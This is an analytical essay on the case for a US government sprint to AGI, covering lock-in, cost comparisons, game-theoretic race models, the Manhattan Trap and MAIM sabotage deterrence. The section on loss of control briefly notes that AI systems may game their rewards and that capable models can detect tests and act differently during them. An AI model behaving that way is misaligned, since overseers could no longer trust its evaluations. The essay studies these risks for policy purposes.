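*AGI and Lock-in* makes a reasonable case for some lock-in. It suggests that people might want to guarantee basic human rights for a very long time, and that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from taking over permanently. An institution could resist every source of change except those its founders approved of, such as voting or moral reflection. On this view, a democracy could make elections permanent while leaving their results open.

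The objection to locking something in is that the people doing it cannot know which of their beliefs are mistaken. The United States Constitution shows the danger on a small scale, because it barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. That rule expired after twenty years, but if the framers had been able to enforce it forever with loyal machines, later generations could not have corrected it, however many people saw that it was wrong.

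Aschenbrenner accepts the principle behind this objection. He supports democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and wants society to rely on experimentation, competition and error correction. This is as good a reason to oppose permanent American supremacy as it is to prevent a permanent dictatorship, since competition between countries also exposes mistakes. Elections in the United States would not fully solve the problem, because billions of people living under American power would have no vote in them.

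### Amodei's coalition

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Mateusz quotes at length, proposes a strategy short of permanent control, in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in AI, "even just a temporary one". The coalition would do this by expanding quickly, securing its supply chain and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority while offering a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries joined, its remaining opponents would become isolated. Eventually they would do better to accept the same bargain and "give up competing with democracies" than to fight a superior foe.

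The plan aims to give the coalition leverage, and a temporary lead might be enough if other countries accepted its offer in time. Mateusz doubts that they would have to accept. DeepSeek nearly matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, so the coalition might have only a short time to make its offer. The terms are also hard for Beijing to accept. Medicine and economic growth are attractive to any government, but the leaders of a one-party state could lose power by joining a coalition that promotes democracy. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal is easier for them in that respect because it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

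The plan's opponents also doubt that its aims are so limited. Katzke and Futerman note that Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the democracies without an equal. They argue that such language gives China and Russia a clear reason to fear for their security. Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests.

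A coalition strong enough to make this offer would also be strong enough to break its promises later. Finnveden and colleagues suggest one speculative solution. Countries that distrusted each other could jointly design AI systems to represent a compromise between their interests, then give those systems the power to enforce it. This could make a treaty permanent, using the same technology that might make one country's rule permanent. Each side would need enough access to the AI to check that the other had not secretly corrupted it.

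## Whether the stakes justify all-out investment

A government that doubts every premise of the sprinters' argument might still be right to act on it, because permanent subjection to another country would be so bad that even a small chance of it could justify a sprint. People insure their houses against unlikely fires for a similar reason. But insurance can be too expensive, and a sprint would be unusually expensive and might not protect the country even if the threat were real.

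### What a sprint would involve

In Webster's account, sprinters put training the best model ahead of everything else. Washington would quickly find sites for enormous data centers and power them with whatever electricity was available soonest. It might even restrict other heavy users of power, such as cryptocurrency miners. It would hoard advanced chips, keep them from China, try to slow China's own work on AGI, and give leading AI researchers visas immediately. It would also have to guard against sabotage, because Webster expects that Beijing might act violently if permanent supremacy were at stake. He thinks the government should protect places such as the Spruce Pine facility, which produces ultra-pure quartz for the chip industry.

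Cutting back the next-generation fighter or attack submarine, as Webster suggests, would not free much money at first. A fighter still in development costs a few billion dollars a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend that much on buildings and equipment in about two days. Most of the savings would come years later, from not buying the finished aircraft and submarines, and sprinters expect the race to be over by then.

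Allies could share the cost if the United States encouraged them to build data centers and loosened its controls on chip exports to the Middle East. Webster warns that this could also help Chinese companies get chips to train their own models.

### The Manhattan Project, Apollo and the data-center boom

Webster compared the $3.3 billion that the US government spent on AI research and development in fiscal year 2025 with $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. Private spending has since risen sharply. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts planned capital spending for 2026 at $220 billion for Amazon, $195 to $205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135 to $145 billion for Meta, a total of $720 to $740 billion. That total includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, so it is not strictly comparable with Webster's $109 billion.

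The programs people usually cite as models for a government sprint were much smaller relative to the economy. The figures below for the Manhattan Project and Apollo come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). Those for the telecommunications boom and the technology companies come from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), which adds Oracle to the other four companies.

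| Spending | Year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 1946 | 0.4% |
| Apollo program, peak year | 1966 | 0.4% |
| Telecommunications boom, peak | late 1990s | about 1.5% |
| Five technology companies | 2025 | 1.2% |
| Five technology companies, forecast | 2026 | 2.4% |
| Five technology companies, estimate | 2027 | 3.4% |

The five companies' figures are worldwide totals, and they were already spending $155 billion in 2022, before the AI boom. Even without that $155 billion, the forecast for 2026 is 1.9 percent of GDP, nearly five times Apollo's peak share.

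A government program that took the same share of today's economy as Apollo did at its peak would cost about $126 billion a year. That is 38 times what the federal government spent on AI research in 2025, but slightly less than Meta plans to spend in 2026. Dreier, in *A new accounting for Apollo*, calculates that the whole effort to reach the Moon, including the Gemini flights and robotic missions, would have cost $702 billion in 2019 at the same share of GDP. The American economy has grown by nearly half in dollar terms since then, so the equivalent is now about $1 trillion. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest companies will probably spend that much in 2027 alone.

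Early estimates of a crash program's cost can also be badly wrong. The Manhattan Project's planners first expected to spend about $148 million by 1944, but the project had cost $2.2 billion by 1946, about fifteen times as much.

### How likely the premises have to be

Let a needless sprint cost 1 and a sprint that secures victory gain 20. Only the ratio matters, so the units can be anything. If p is the chance that the sprinters' premises are true, the sprint pays when:

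20 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

This is true whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5 percent, so a government could follow the sprinters' advice even if it thought they were almost certainly wrong.

However, this calculation assumes that the country would certainly lose without a sprint and certainly win with one. If the extra money only raises the chance of winning from, say, 60 to 70 percent, the expected gain falls from 20 to 2 and the threshold rises to one third.

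The formula also leaves out the cost of the sprint when the premises are true, although the country would pay for it then too. Including that cost matters little if the gain is 20 but a lot if it is 2.

| Added chance of winning | Expected gain if the premises are true | Threshold | Threshold if the cost always counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 20 | 5% | 5% |
| 50 points | 10 | 9% | 10% |
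| 10 points | 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 5 points | 1 | 50% | 100% |

The United States is probably far from the first row. Its companies already lead by several months, and the public evidence does not show that China is sprinting. If the United States has an 80 percent chance of being first without a sprint, spending can add at most 20 percentage points. The threshold would then be at least 20 percent, or 25 percent if the cost always counts.

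Besides wasting money, a needless sprint could help China secure its industrial dominance. If that raised the loss from 1 to 5, the threshold for a ten-point improvement would rise from 33 percent to 71 percent.

### Multiplying the premises

The argument has five premises, and p is the chance that all of them are true. If each premise has a 50 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, p is about 3 percent, which is below every threshold in the table. If each has a 70 percent chance, p is about 17 percent, which is above the threshold if the sprint adds 50 percentage points to the chance of winning but not if it adds ten.

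Multiplying the premises' separate probabilities can make the case look weaker than it is, because the premises depend on one another. Suppose someone thinks an intelligence explosion has a 50 percent chance of happening. They give each premise an 80 percent chance if it happens and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't. Each premise then has a 50 percent chance overall, but the chance that all five are true is about 16 percent, not the 3 percent they would get by multiplying the five overall chances. The correct calculation multiplies the probability of each premise given that the earlier ones are true.

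However, some premises make others less likely. If a rival is racing hard, the leader will have more trouble keeping its lead. And if AGI is very near, government money may arrive too late to affect who builds it.

The calculation also counts a victory as worthless unless the winner's power becomes permanent. This understates the case for all-out investment, since a few years of military superiority would be worth something, but the effect may be small. Suppose a temporary victory is worth 5. If each premise has a 70 percent chance of being true, there is about a 7 percent chance that the winner's power is temporary and every other premise is true. Including this possibility raises the expected gain from victory by only about a tenth.

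### When the stakes are enormous

Sprinters would say that victory is worth far more than 20 times the cost of a failed sprint. If a failed sprint costs $300 billion, 20 times that is $6 trillion, about a fifth of one year's American output. Most Americans would presumably give up more than that to avoid permanent foreign rule. If victory is worth 1,000 times the cost, a sprint that adds only ten percentage points to the chance of winning is worthwhile once the premises are about 1 percent likely.

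The objection is that reasoning of this kind can justify anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a fantastic reward tomorrow. However little you trust him, he can always name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Sprinters would be doing the same thing if they answered every doubt about their premises by raising the value they assign to victory.

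A chance of 3 or 17 percent is not absurdly small, though, and governments rightly prepare for less likely disasters. The objection applies better to people who count the enormous stakes on only one side. AGI that nobody could control might also be worth minus 1,000. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AGI is near and that, if it is, haste would make a loss of control one percentage point more likely. The expected loss is 5 (0.5 × 0.01 × 1,000). If there is a 3 percent chance that all five premises are true, and the sprint would then add ten percentage points to the chance of winning, the expected gain is only 3 (0.03 × 0.1 × 1,000). High stakes therefore make small changes in probability important, but we can't tell from the stakes alone whether a sprint would change the probabilities for the better.

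A country can go all-out on only a few things, and advocates of preventing engineered pandemics or nuclear war can claim stakes of similar size. They would want to know how much each additional billion dollars reduces the danger, and advocates of all-out investment in AGI have to answer the same question.

### Spending in stages

Marathoners can accept that the stakes are high and still object to spending all the money now. Webster calls their approach a "natural hedge" because Washington can scale its efforts up or down as evidence comes in. Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later "option value".

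Suppose a government gives the premises a 17 percent chance of being true and expects a full sprint to add 50 percentage points to its chance of winning. Sprinting today has an expected value of 0.7 (0.17 × 10 − 1). If the government instead spent 0.2 on preparations and paid the other 0.8 only if the premises turned out to be true, the expected value would be about 1.4, because in most cases it would save the 0.8.

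This assumes that the government recognizes the right moment and still has time to act. If it would miss its chance by waiting more than about 42 percent of the time, sprinting immediately is better.

The warning could easily be short. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier within three months in 2026, and companies use their best models internally before outsiders see them. Construction is slow. Fitzgerald reports that Meta will not start leasing two large data centers under construction in Texas and Louisiana until 2028 and 2029. Webster does not expect substantial use of advanced nuclear reactors until the 2030s, and a new chip factory usually takes several years to build. A government that waited for a clear signal before starting any of these projects might have nothing ready in time.

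The marathoners' best reply is to start with whatever takes longest. Webster suggests preparing the ground for a huge government data-center campus without committing to build all of it. Washington could also approve transmission lines, order generators and reserve land. If AGI did not arrive, factories and hospitals could still use the electricity. Chips can wait longer because they lose value quickly and American companies already own vast numbers of them. In an emergency, Washington could rent computing power or use its legal powers to put its own orders first.

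China may find it easier to scale up. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief notes that China adds more electricity capacity each year than the rest of the world combined, and Webster mentions reports that many Chinese AI data centers are unused. Those data centers may be a waste of money, but they would be useful if Beijing decided on an all-out push for AGI.

Doing very little, as some skeptics recommend, has less option value than it seems. Webster points out that if the skeptics were wrong, the United States might have to spend more to catch up than it would have spent on either of the other strategies.

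### What railways and cable left behind

Skeptics compare the AI boom to earlier investment manias that ruined investors. Defenders of heavy spending reply that those manias also produced railways and communications networks that people kept using.

At the peak of Britain's railway boom in the 1830s, investors committed to spending more than 8 percent of GDP. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, quotes the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who found that investors who held on eventually did well. Investors in the larger boom of the 1840s did not, and Odlyzko calls the 1860s boom a disaster for investors. Yet according to *Railway mania of the 1860s*, a few years of that boom produced about half of the growth in Britain's network between 1860 and its peak around 1914.

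The historian William Quinn told Harford that paying for Britain's railways through a bubble produced a very inefficient network, which still causes problems. In the 1830s, up to four companies sometimes planned rival lines at the same time.

The American record is more encouraging. Wachter and Wachter report that the country had about 9,000 miles of track in 1850, 164,000 in 1890 and 254,000 at the peak in 1916. It abandoned about 63 percent of that peak mileage, mostly decades later, after cars and highways had replaced many of the trains. Output per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910, although railroads were only one of the causes.

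The telecommunications boom left behind assets of more doubtful value. The Dallas Fed (2002) estimated that companies laid $90 billion worth of fiber-optic cable, about 39 million miles, between 1997 and 2001. In June 2001, Deseret News reported that 95 percent of fiber-optic lines were idle. The price of a ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 phone calls had fallen from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million. According to Litan (2002), shareholders in the industry lost roughly $2 trillion and half a million workers lost their jobs.

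Odlyzko (2023), in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, had the impression that companies never put much of the unused cable into service, because better fiber came onto the market, although people often say that the cable later carried the modern internet. Some companies did reuse the empty conduits, the pipes that hold the cable, for newer fiber. Odlyzko added that he would like to see real data. If he is right, the conduits, which were the least advanced part of the investment, stayed useful the longest.

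The benefits that defenders of these booms point to went mostly to the public. The economist William Nordhaus, whom Harford also cites, estimated that American companies kept only 3.7 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. This is a good reason to tolerate investors' losses, but it does not strengthen the case for a race. Britain's rivals had to come to Britain to use its railways, whereas much of the value of AI research is knowledge that other countries can use at home.

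### How long AI chips last

Track and conduits can last for decades, but chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner. Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to last six years. The rest went to data centers, which it expects to last seven to 40 years.

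Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, so that companies replace most of it within four years. At that rate, servers bought for $65 are worth about $21 after four years and less than $4 after ten. Kshirsagar (2025), in *AI Chip Lifespans*, agrees that older chips will find buyers, but not at prices that would justify a life of five or six years.

Some evidence suggests that AI chips stay useful for years. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that chips the company shipped six years earlier were still in full use, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT. Nvidia has an interest in making that claim, but chips too slow to train the newest models can still run models that answer users' questions. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argued in a 2026 interview that an H100, a widely used Nvidia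 chip, was worth more than it had been three years earlier. That increase could be due to a shortage, in which case the chip might lose value quickly once supply caught up.

A sprint that starts too early is therefore especially wasteful. On Wachter and Wachter's assumption, if a government fills its data centers five years before AGI arrives, the chips will retain less than a quarter of their value. Webster's sprinters want to hoard chips, which might keep them from China for a while, but the hoard would lose value every year. The buildings and power lines would keep more of their value, like the conduits in Odlyzko's account.

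### What government money would add

Private companies are already spending on a scale that no peacetime American research program has approached. Their managers evidently expect large profits, but they could be wrong. Wachter and Wachter warn of "the largest misallocation of capital in history" if the expected productivity boom fails to come.

Government money would matter most if investors pulled back. According to a Reuters analysis cited in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026), capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle reached $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than the $542.9 billion in cash that their businesses generated. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that four of the five lost a combined $900 billion in market value after announcing their third-quarter results. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion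 by selling shares. If companies like these could no longer raise enough money, Washington could keep construction going, but it would first have to decide whether investors were right to pull back.

At the moment, supply is a limit as well as money. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded the company's supply. Yet Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Apricitas (2026), an economics newsletter, found that the price of computer memory had more than tripled within a year. More government money in such a market would partly just raise prices for everyone.

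An Apollo-sized program of $126 billion a year would raise the five companies' total spending by about 17 percent. Their spending has roughly doubled in 2026, and at that rate it grows by 17 percent in less than three months. If higher prices absorbed two-thirds of the government's money, the program would add only about as much as one month of that growth. The money could do more for research if Washington devoted all of it to one project, because the companies use much of their equipment to serve customers. Even so, a ten-point increase in the chance of winning seems more realistic than a 50-point increase.

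Some of the most useful things a government could do cost relatively little, and the United States could do them without giving up military hardware such as submarines. It could speed up permits for power lines, admit more researchers, and help companies protect their models from foreign spies. According to The Cipher Brief's article, the American military can take more than a year to certify a new model and its vendor, so a faster process might do more for national defense than a slightly better model.

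The Congressional Research Service's report also describes a large program that went badly. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, the federal government spent heavily on energy technology, reaching 0.1 percent of GDP at the peak. Unlike the Manhattan Project and Apollo, which each had one clear goal and the government as the customer, the energy program had several conflicting goals and needed private buyers for its results. Part of the program, the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, supported large projects that companies thought too risky to fund alone. It closed in 1986, partly because oil had become cheap again. A government AGI program would have some of the same weaknesses, since experts disagree about what would count as success and private companies would be both its suppliers and its competitors.

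## How racing changes what the rival does and how safe AGI is

A sprint to AGI could change both how hard a rival tries and how dangerous AGI will be, so a government that treats these as fixed might misjudge whether the sprint is worth the money. If China responded by sprinting too, the United States would have spent the money and barely improved its position. If both countries then cut corners on safety, the winner might build an AI that it could not control.

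### What China is trying to build

China's companies and its government seem to want different things. Several companies openly aim for AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's goal was AGI, according to the newsletter High Capacity. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports that he later described three internal bets on how to reach AGI: mathematics and coding, natural language, and models that handle images and sound as well as text.

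The Chinese government talks mostly about putting AI to use. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals and laboratories, and are not aiming for AGI. The spending fits his account, since Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. The Wire China also found no sign of a major investment in a project to build AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project.

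The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues the opposite. It says that Beijing and several provinces have written AGI into local programs since 2020, and that the 2025 AI+ plan contains targets linked to AGI. On this reading, China's leaders think frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption support each other, so evidence that they want adoption does not show that they are uninterested in AGI.

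That last point is sound, but the documents are weaker evidence than they look. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". When High Capacity examined a Beijing city plan that uses the term, it found ordinary support for computing power, data and models, and nothing about a radical transformation of society. (Chan writes High Capacity, so it is not independent of his testimony.)

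CNAS considered four interpretations of China's behavior and concluded that the truth is a messy mixture of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not the "North Star" for Chinese AI researchers that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. A secret state program remains possible, but a very large one would be hard to hide because a rival can watch electricity use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Katzke and Futerman make this point about an American project, but it also applies to a Chinese one.

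This evidence suggests that Chinese companies want to build AGI but that their government has not yet given them the means. That could change quickly if the government changed its mind, and American behavior could influence whether it does.

### Two races that fed on fear

In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much faster and better armed than older ones that they looked obsolete. Britain had the most older battleships, so it had the most to lose. Germany, which had been expanding its navy since 1898, could now compete from a more even start, and in 1908 it raised its building rate to four large warships a year.

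Misjudgment then made the race worse. In March 1909 Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the British navy, warned Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, but it had only nine by then. After a public outcry, the government ordered eight new ships in 1909, although it had at first committed to only four.

This case partly supports the sprinters. The United States and Japan were already working on similar ships, so Britain might have lost its head start if it had held back. Britain also stayed ahead of Germany, with a much larger fleet when war broke out in 1914. But it had paid for a bigger race than it needed to and had made an enemy of Germany in the process.

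The "missile gap" is a clearer case of racing a rival that was barely competing. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies expected it to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy promised in his 1960 campaign to close the gap. By September 1961, photographs from new spy satellites had led the agencies to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the real number was smaller.

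The United States had been ahead all along, but it went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said in a 1967 speech that the country would not have built so large an arsenal if it had known what the Soviet Union was planning. He added that the later Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one.

Satellites could settle that argument because missiles on launch pads can be photographed and counted. AI capabilities are harder to measure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that assessments of them are imprecise and often wrong, so two countries could easily reach different conclusions about who is ahead. A boast by a Chinese or American company might therefore go unchecked for longer than Khrushchev's did.

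American policy has already changed China's behavior on computer chips. Chan says China is running a "Manhattan Project-like program" for chips, not AGI. Beijing had wanted its own chip industry for decades, but he says two rounds of American restrictions, under the first Trump administration and then under Biden, made it a national priority. Nvidia held at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but in 2025 Chinese companies supplied nearly 41 percent of the country's AI chips. Chan thinks the controls slowed Chinese AI in the short run but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long run. The controls may still have been worthwhile, but China's response to them is a reason to expect that it would also respond to an American sprint toward AGI.

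### When racing pays

Game theory can help work out what each country should do when the result depends on what the other does. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the sprinters' view of the contest and change it in three steps. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for one country, and the other country faces the same choice.

| Who races | Sprinters' view | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting that the winner dominates | After counting the gains from cooperation |
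|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Only this country | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the rival | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both countries | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. Racing gives a side 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races.

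In the second column, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a race between both countries from 2 to 1 because of the risks of war, misuse and loss of control. In the third, they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only in the strict sense. If the rival holds back, racing and holding back both give 3, but if the rival races, racing gives 1 and holding back gives 0. Racing is still weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse and sometimes better, so a country that saw any chance of its rival racing would still race.

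But their own reasons justify a lower number for racing alone, because a country that races alone also has less time for safety work and might provoke an attack. Suppose racing alone is worth 2, and let q be the chance that the rival races. Racing then gives 2 × (1 − q) + 1 × q, or 2 − q, and holding back gives 3 × (1 − q). Racing is better only if q is more than 50 percent.

In the last column, the value of mutual restraint rises to 5, since countries that cooperate could also work together on safety. Racing is then the better choice only if the rival is more than 67 percent likely to race. Katzke and Futerman use more extreme numbers, with 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a race between both and 0 for being left behind. With their numbers, that likelihood has to be above 89 percent. They call this a trust dilemma, because each side wants to hold back as long as it trusts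 the other to do the same.

None of these thresholds was measured, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the outcomes matters, not the exact numbers. The tables are useful because they show that critics reject the sprinters' view that racing while the rival holds back is better than mutual restraint.

The tables also treat the rival's choice as independent of one's own, but China can see what the United States does and respond. Suppose an American sprint would certainly set off a Chinese one. Racing would then be worth 2, even by the sprinters' own numbers. Holding back would be worth 3 if China also held back and 0 if it didn't, so it would be the better choice if China was more than two-thirds likely to hold back too. Aschenbrenner forecasts that China will start sprinting once it sees what is at stake, whatever Washington does. If he is right, American restraint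 gains very little.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for RAND, reaches similar conclusions with a different game. In Root's first version, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. He then adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the option of striking first, and each makes the contest less stable. The result for repeated rounds is unusual, because in many games players cooperate more when they know they will meet again. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that build up over time for everyone, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI to others, and AI that pursues the wrong goals. In his model, as in the tables, two countries that see AGI only as a prize will race for it, but they might stop if they also see it as a shared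 danger.

A country may build superintelligence even if it sees the danger. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. The United States therefore goes ahead. An agreement could change that decision only if it brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent and American leaders believed that it had.

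### Why a close race is less safe

Loss of control means that people can no longer stop or correct an AI that acts in ways they did not intend. Engineers shape an AI's goals indirectly, by rewarding behavior that looks right, and the AI may learn to get the reward in some other way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also notes that the most capable models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them. A system that passes every test might therefore still misbehave in use.

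Experts disagree about how likely AGI is to cause a catastrophe, but we don't need to settle that to see why a race could make one more likely. In the standard model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

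The teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which is called enmity (e) in the model. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If enmity is 1, a team considers losing just as bad as a disaster, so it has nothing to lose by risking a disaster to win.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader takes too many precautions, the follower can overtake it by taking fewer. The safest the leader can afford to be is:

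s = Δ / e (or 1, if Δ is larger than e)

| Leader's advantage | Chance of disaster if enmity is 1 | Chance of disaster if enmity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

A larger lead makes the outcome safer, and more hostility makes it more dangerous. If the leader's advantage is 0.3 and talk about national survival raises enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 70 percent, even though nobody's technology has changed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry about this effect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes their warning that officials who could not bear to fall behind might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control".

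More competitors also increase the danger. If enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the top team's average lead falls from one third with two teams to one sixth with five, so the average chance of disaster rises from 67 to 83 percent. If capabilities range from 0 to 4 instead, skill matters more than cutting corners, and the average chance of disaster with two teams is only 23 percent.

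Information about the teams' capabilities can make disaster more likely. If the two teams in the first example knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each would choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster would be 50 percent instead of 67. A team that knows the contest is close will cut safety to avoid losing. This counts against having governments monitor each other's progress, but the model leaves out the possibility that monitoring could help them agree on limits.

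The percentages come from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. One especially harsh assumption is that a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Real companies also have commercial reasons to be careful, since customers do not want an AI that deletes their files. But the model's basic logic still holds under milder assumptions, as long as precautions slow a team down and losing the race is bad for it.

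Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Much of the researchers' work is testing whether a model is too dangerous to build or release, and a country that is unwilling to stop gains little from such tests.

Sprinters reasonably answer part of this. They argue that researchers may learn more about controlling advanced AI from advanced AI than from weaker models, and that capable AI could itself do safety research. If so, slowing down would delay the solution as well as the danger. But this is a reason to spend more time with each new model once it exists, and a race shortens that time.

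### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions that make a race worth winning also imply that racing is too dangerous. They grant two of the sprinters' assumptions: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, put their survival first and understand what is coming.

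If Chinese leaders believed that an American project was about to make China's nuclear weapons useless, they would have strong reasons to stop the project with cyberattacks, or even with missiles aimed at data centers and chip factories. A limited attack would risk a wider war, but they might prefer that risk to permanent subjection.

A rough calculation shows how the two dangers are connected. If Chinese leaders considered subjection and all-out war equally bad, an attack would make sense to them when:

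(chance that the American project would succeed) × (chance that the attack would stop it) > (chance that the attack would lead to all-out war)

If Chinese planners thought the American project was 60 percent likely to succeed and an attack was 50 percent likely to stop it, they would attack at any risk of all-out war below 30 percent. If they gave the project only a 10 percent chance of success, the risk would have to be below 5 percent. An American who is confident that superintelligence will bring dominance should expect well-informed Chinese planners to be confident too, and so more willing to attack.

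Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to. The United States might keep its project secret, which is unlikely at the necessary scale. Or China might hold off from attacking because it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be very close, and the United States would not have the comfortable lead that is supposed to leave time for safety. Spying creates a similar dilemma. The American project helps China keep up if China can steal the results, and gives China more reason to attack if it can't.

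In a war game about a race to advanced AI, the players who were behind regularly started fighting. This is weak evidence of what a real rival would do, since people take risks in a game that they would not take if real cities were at stake.

The argument is strongest against people who claim that superintelligence will bring certain and total dominance. It has less force against someone who expects only leverage, because China would hardly start a war to prevent that. It also assumes that governments will act on the theory of superintelligence before they have seen it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which shares two authors with *Against racing to AGI*, doubts this. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power to stop something that looks harmless. The paper adds that this could change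 if the other side's AI was visibly in an intelligence explosion. The United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

The second part of Katzke and Futerman's argument concerns loss of control, and it doesn't depend on what Beijing believes. An AI that could defeat China's armed forces could presumably defeat America's as well, so losing control of it would be catastrophic. To give a decisive advantage, AI would have to improve very quickly, because slow progress would give rivals time to copy it or interfere. That speed would also make losing control more likely, because methods for controlling one generation of AI may fail on a much more capable one, and engineers would have little time to develop new ones. If advocates of racing assume such rapid progress when they estimate the benefits of winning, they therefore also have to account for the danger it adds.

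Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. Someone who thinks the danger is tiny can accept that rapid progress multiplies it and still want to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 40 percent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such an AI would not necessarily succeed in gaining power, but it is hard to give that answer and also believe the danger is tiny.

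### Sabotage as a form of deterrence

Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (who used to run Google) and Alexandr Wang (who founded Scale AI) think that countries could use the threat of attack to prevent a race. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. Under it, any country that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so no country would try.

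The rivals would start with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, and move to open cyberattacks if that failed. They would bomb data centers only as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such attacks would be cheaper and more reliable than trying to win a race.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage is believable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither country could do enough damage without using nuclear weapons. If so, a government that threatened sabotage would have to choose between an attack too weak to work and a nuclear attack that would be suicidal.

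Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the idea more seriously but see several ways it could fail. Each side would have to know that the other considered superintelligence worth fighting over, and a government that didn't understand this might cross the line by accident. The line would also be harder to recognize than a nuclear explosion, and it would move as better algorithms gradually reduced the number of chips a dangerous AI needs. Eventually, a project would no longer require a data center large enough to find and bomb.

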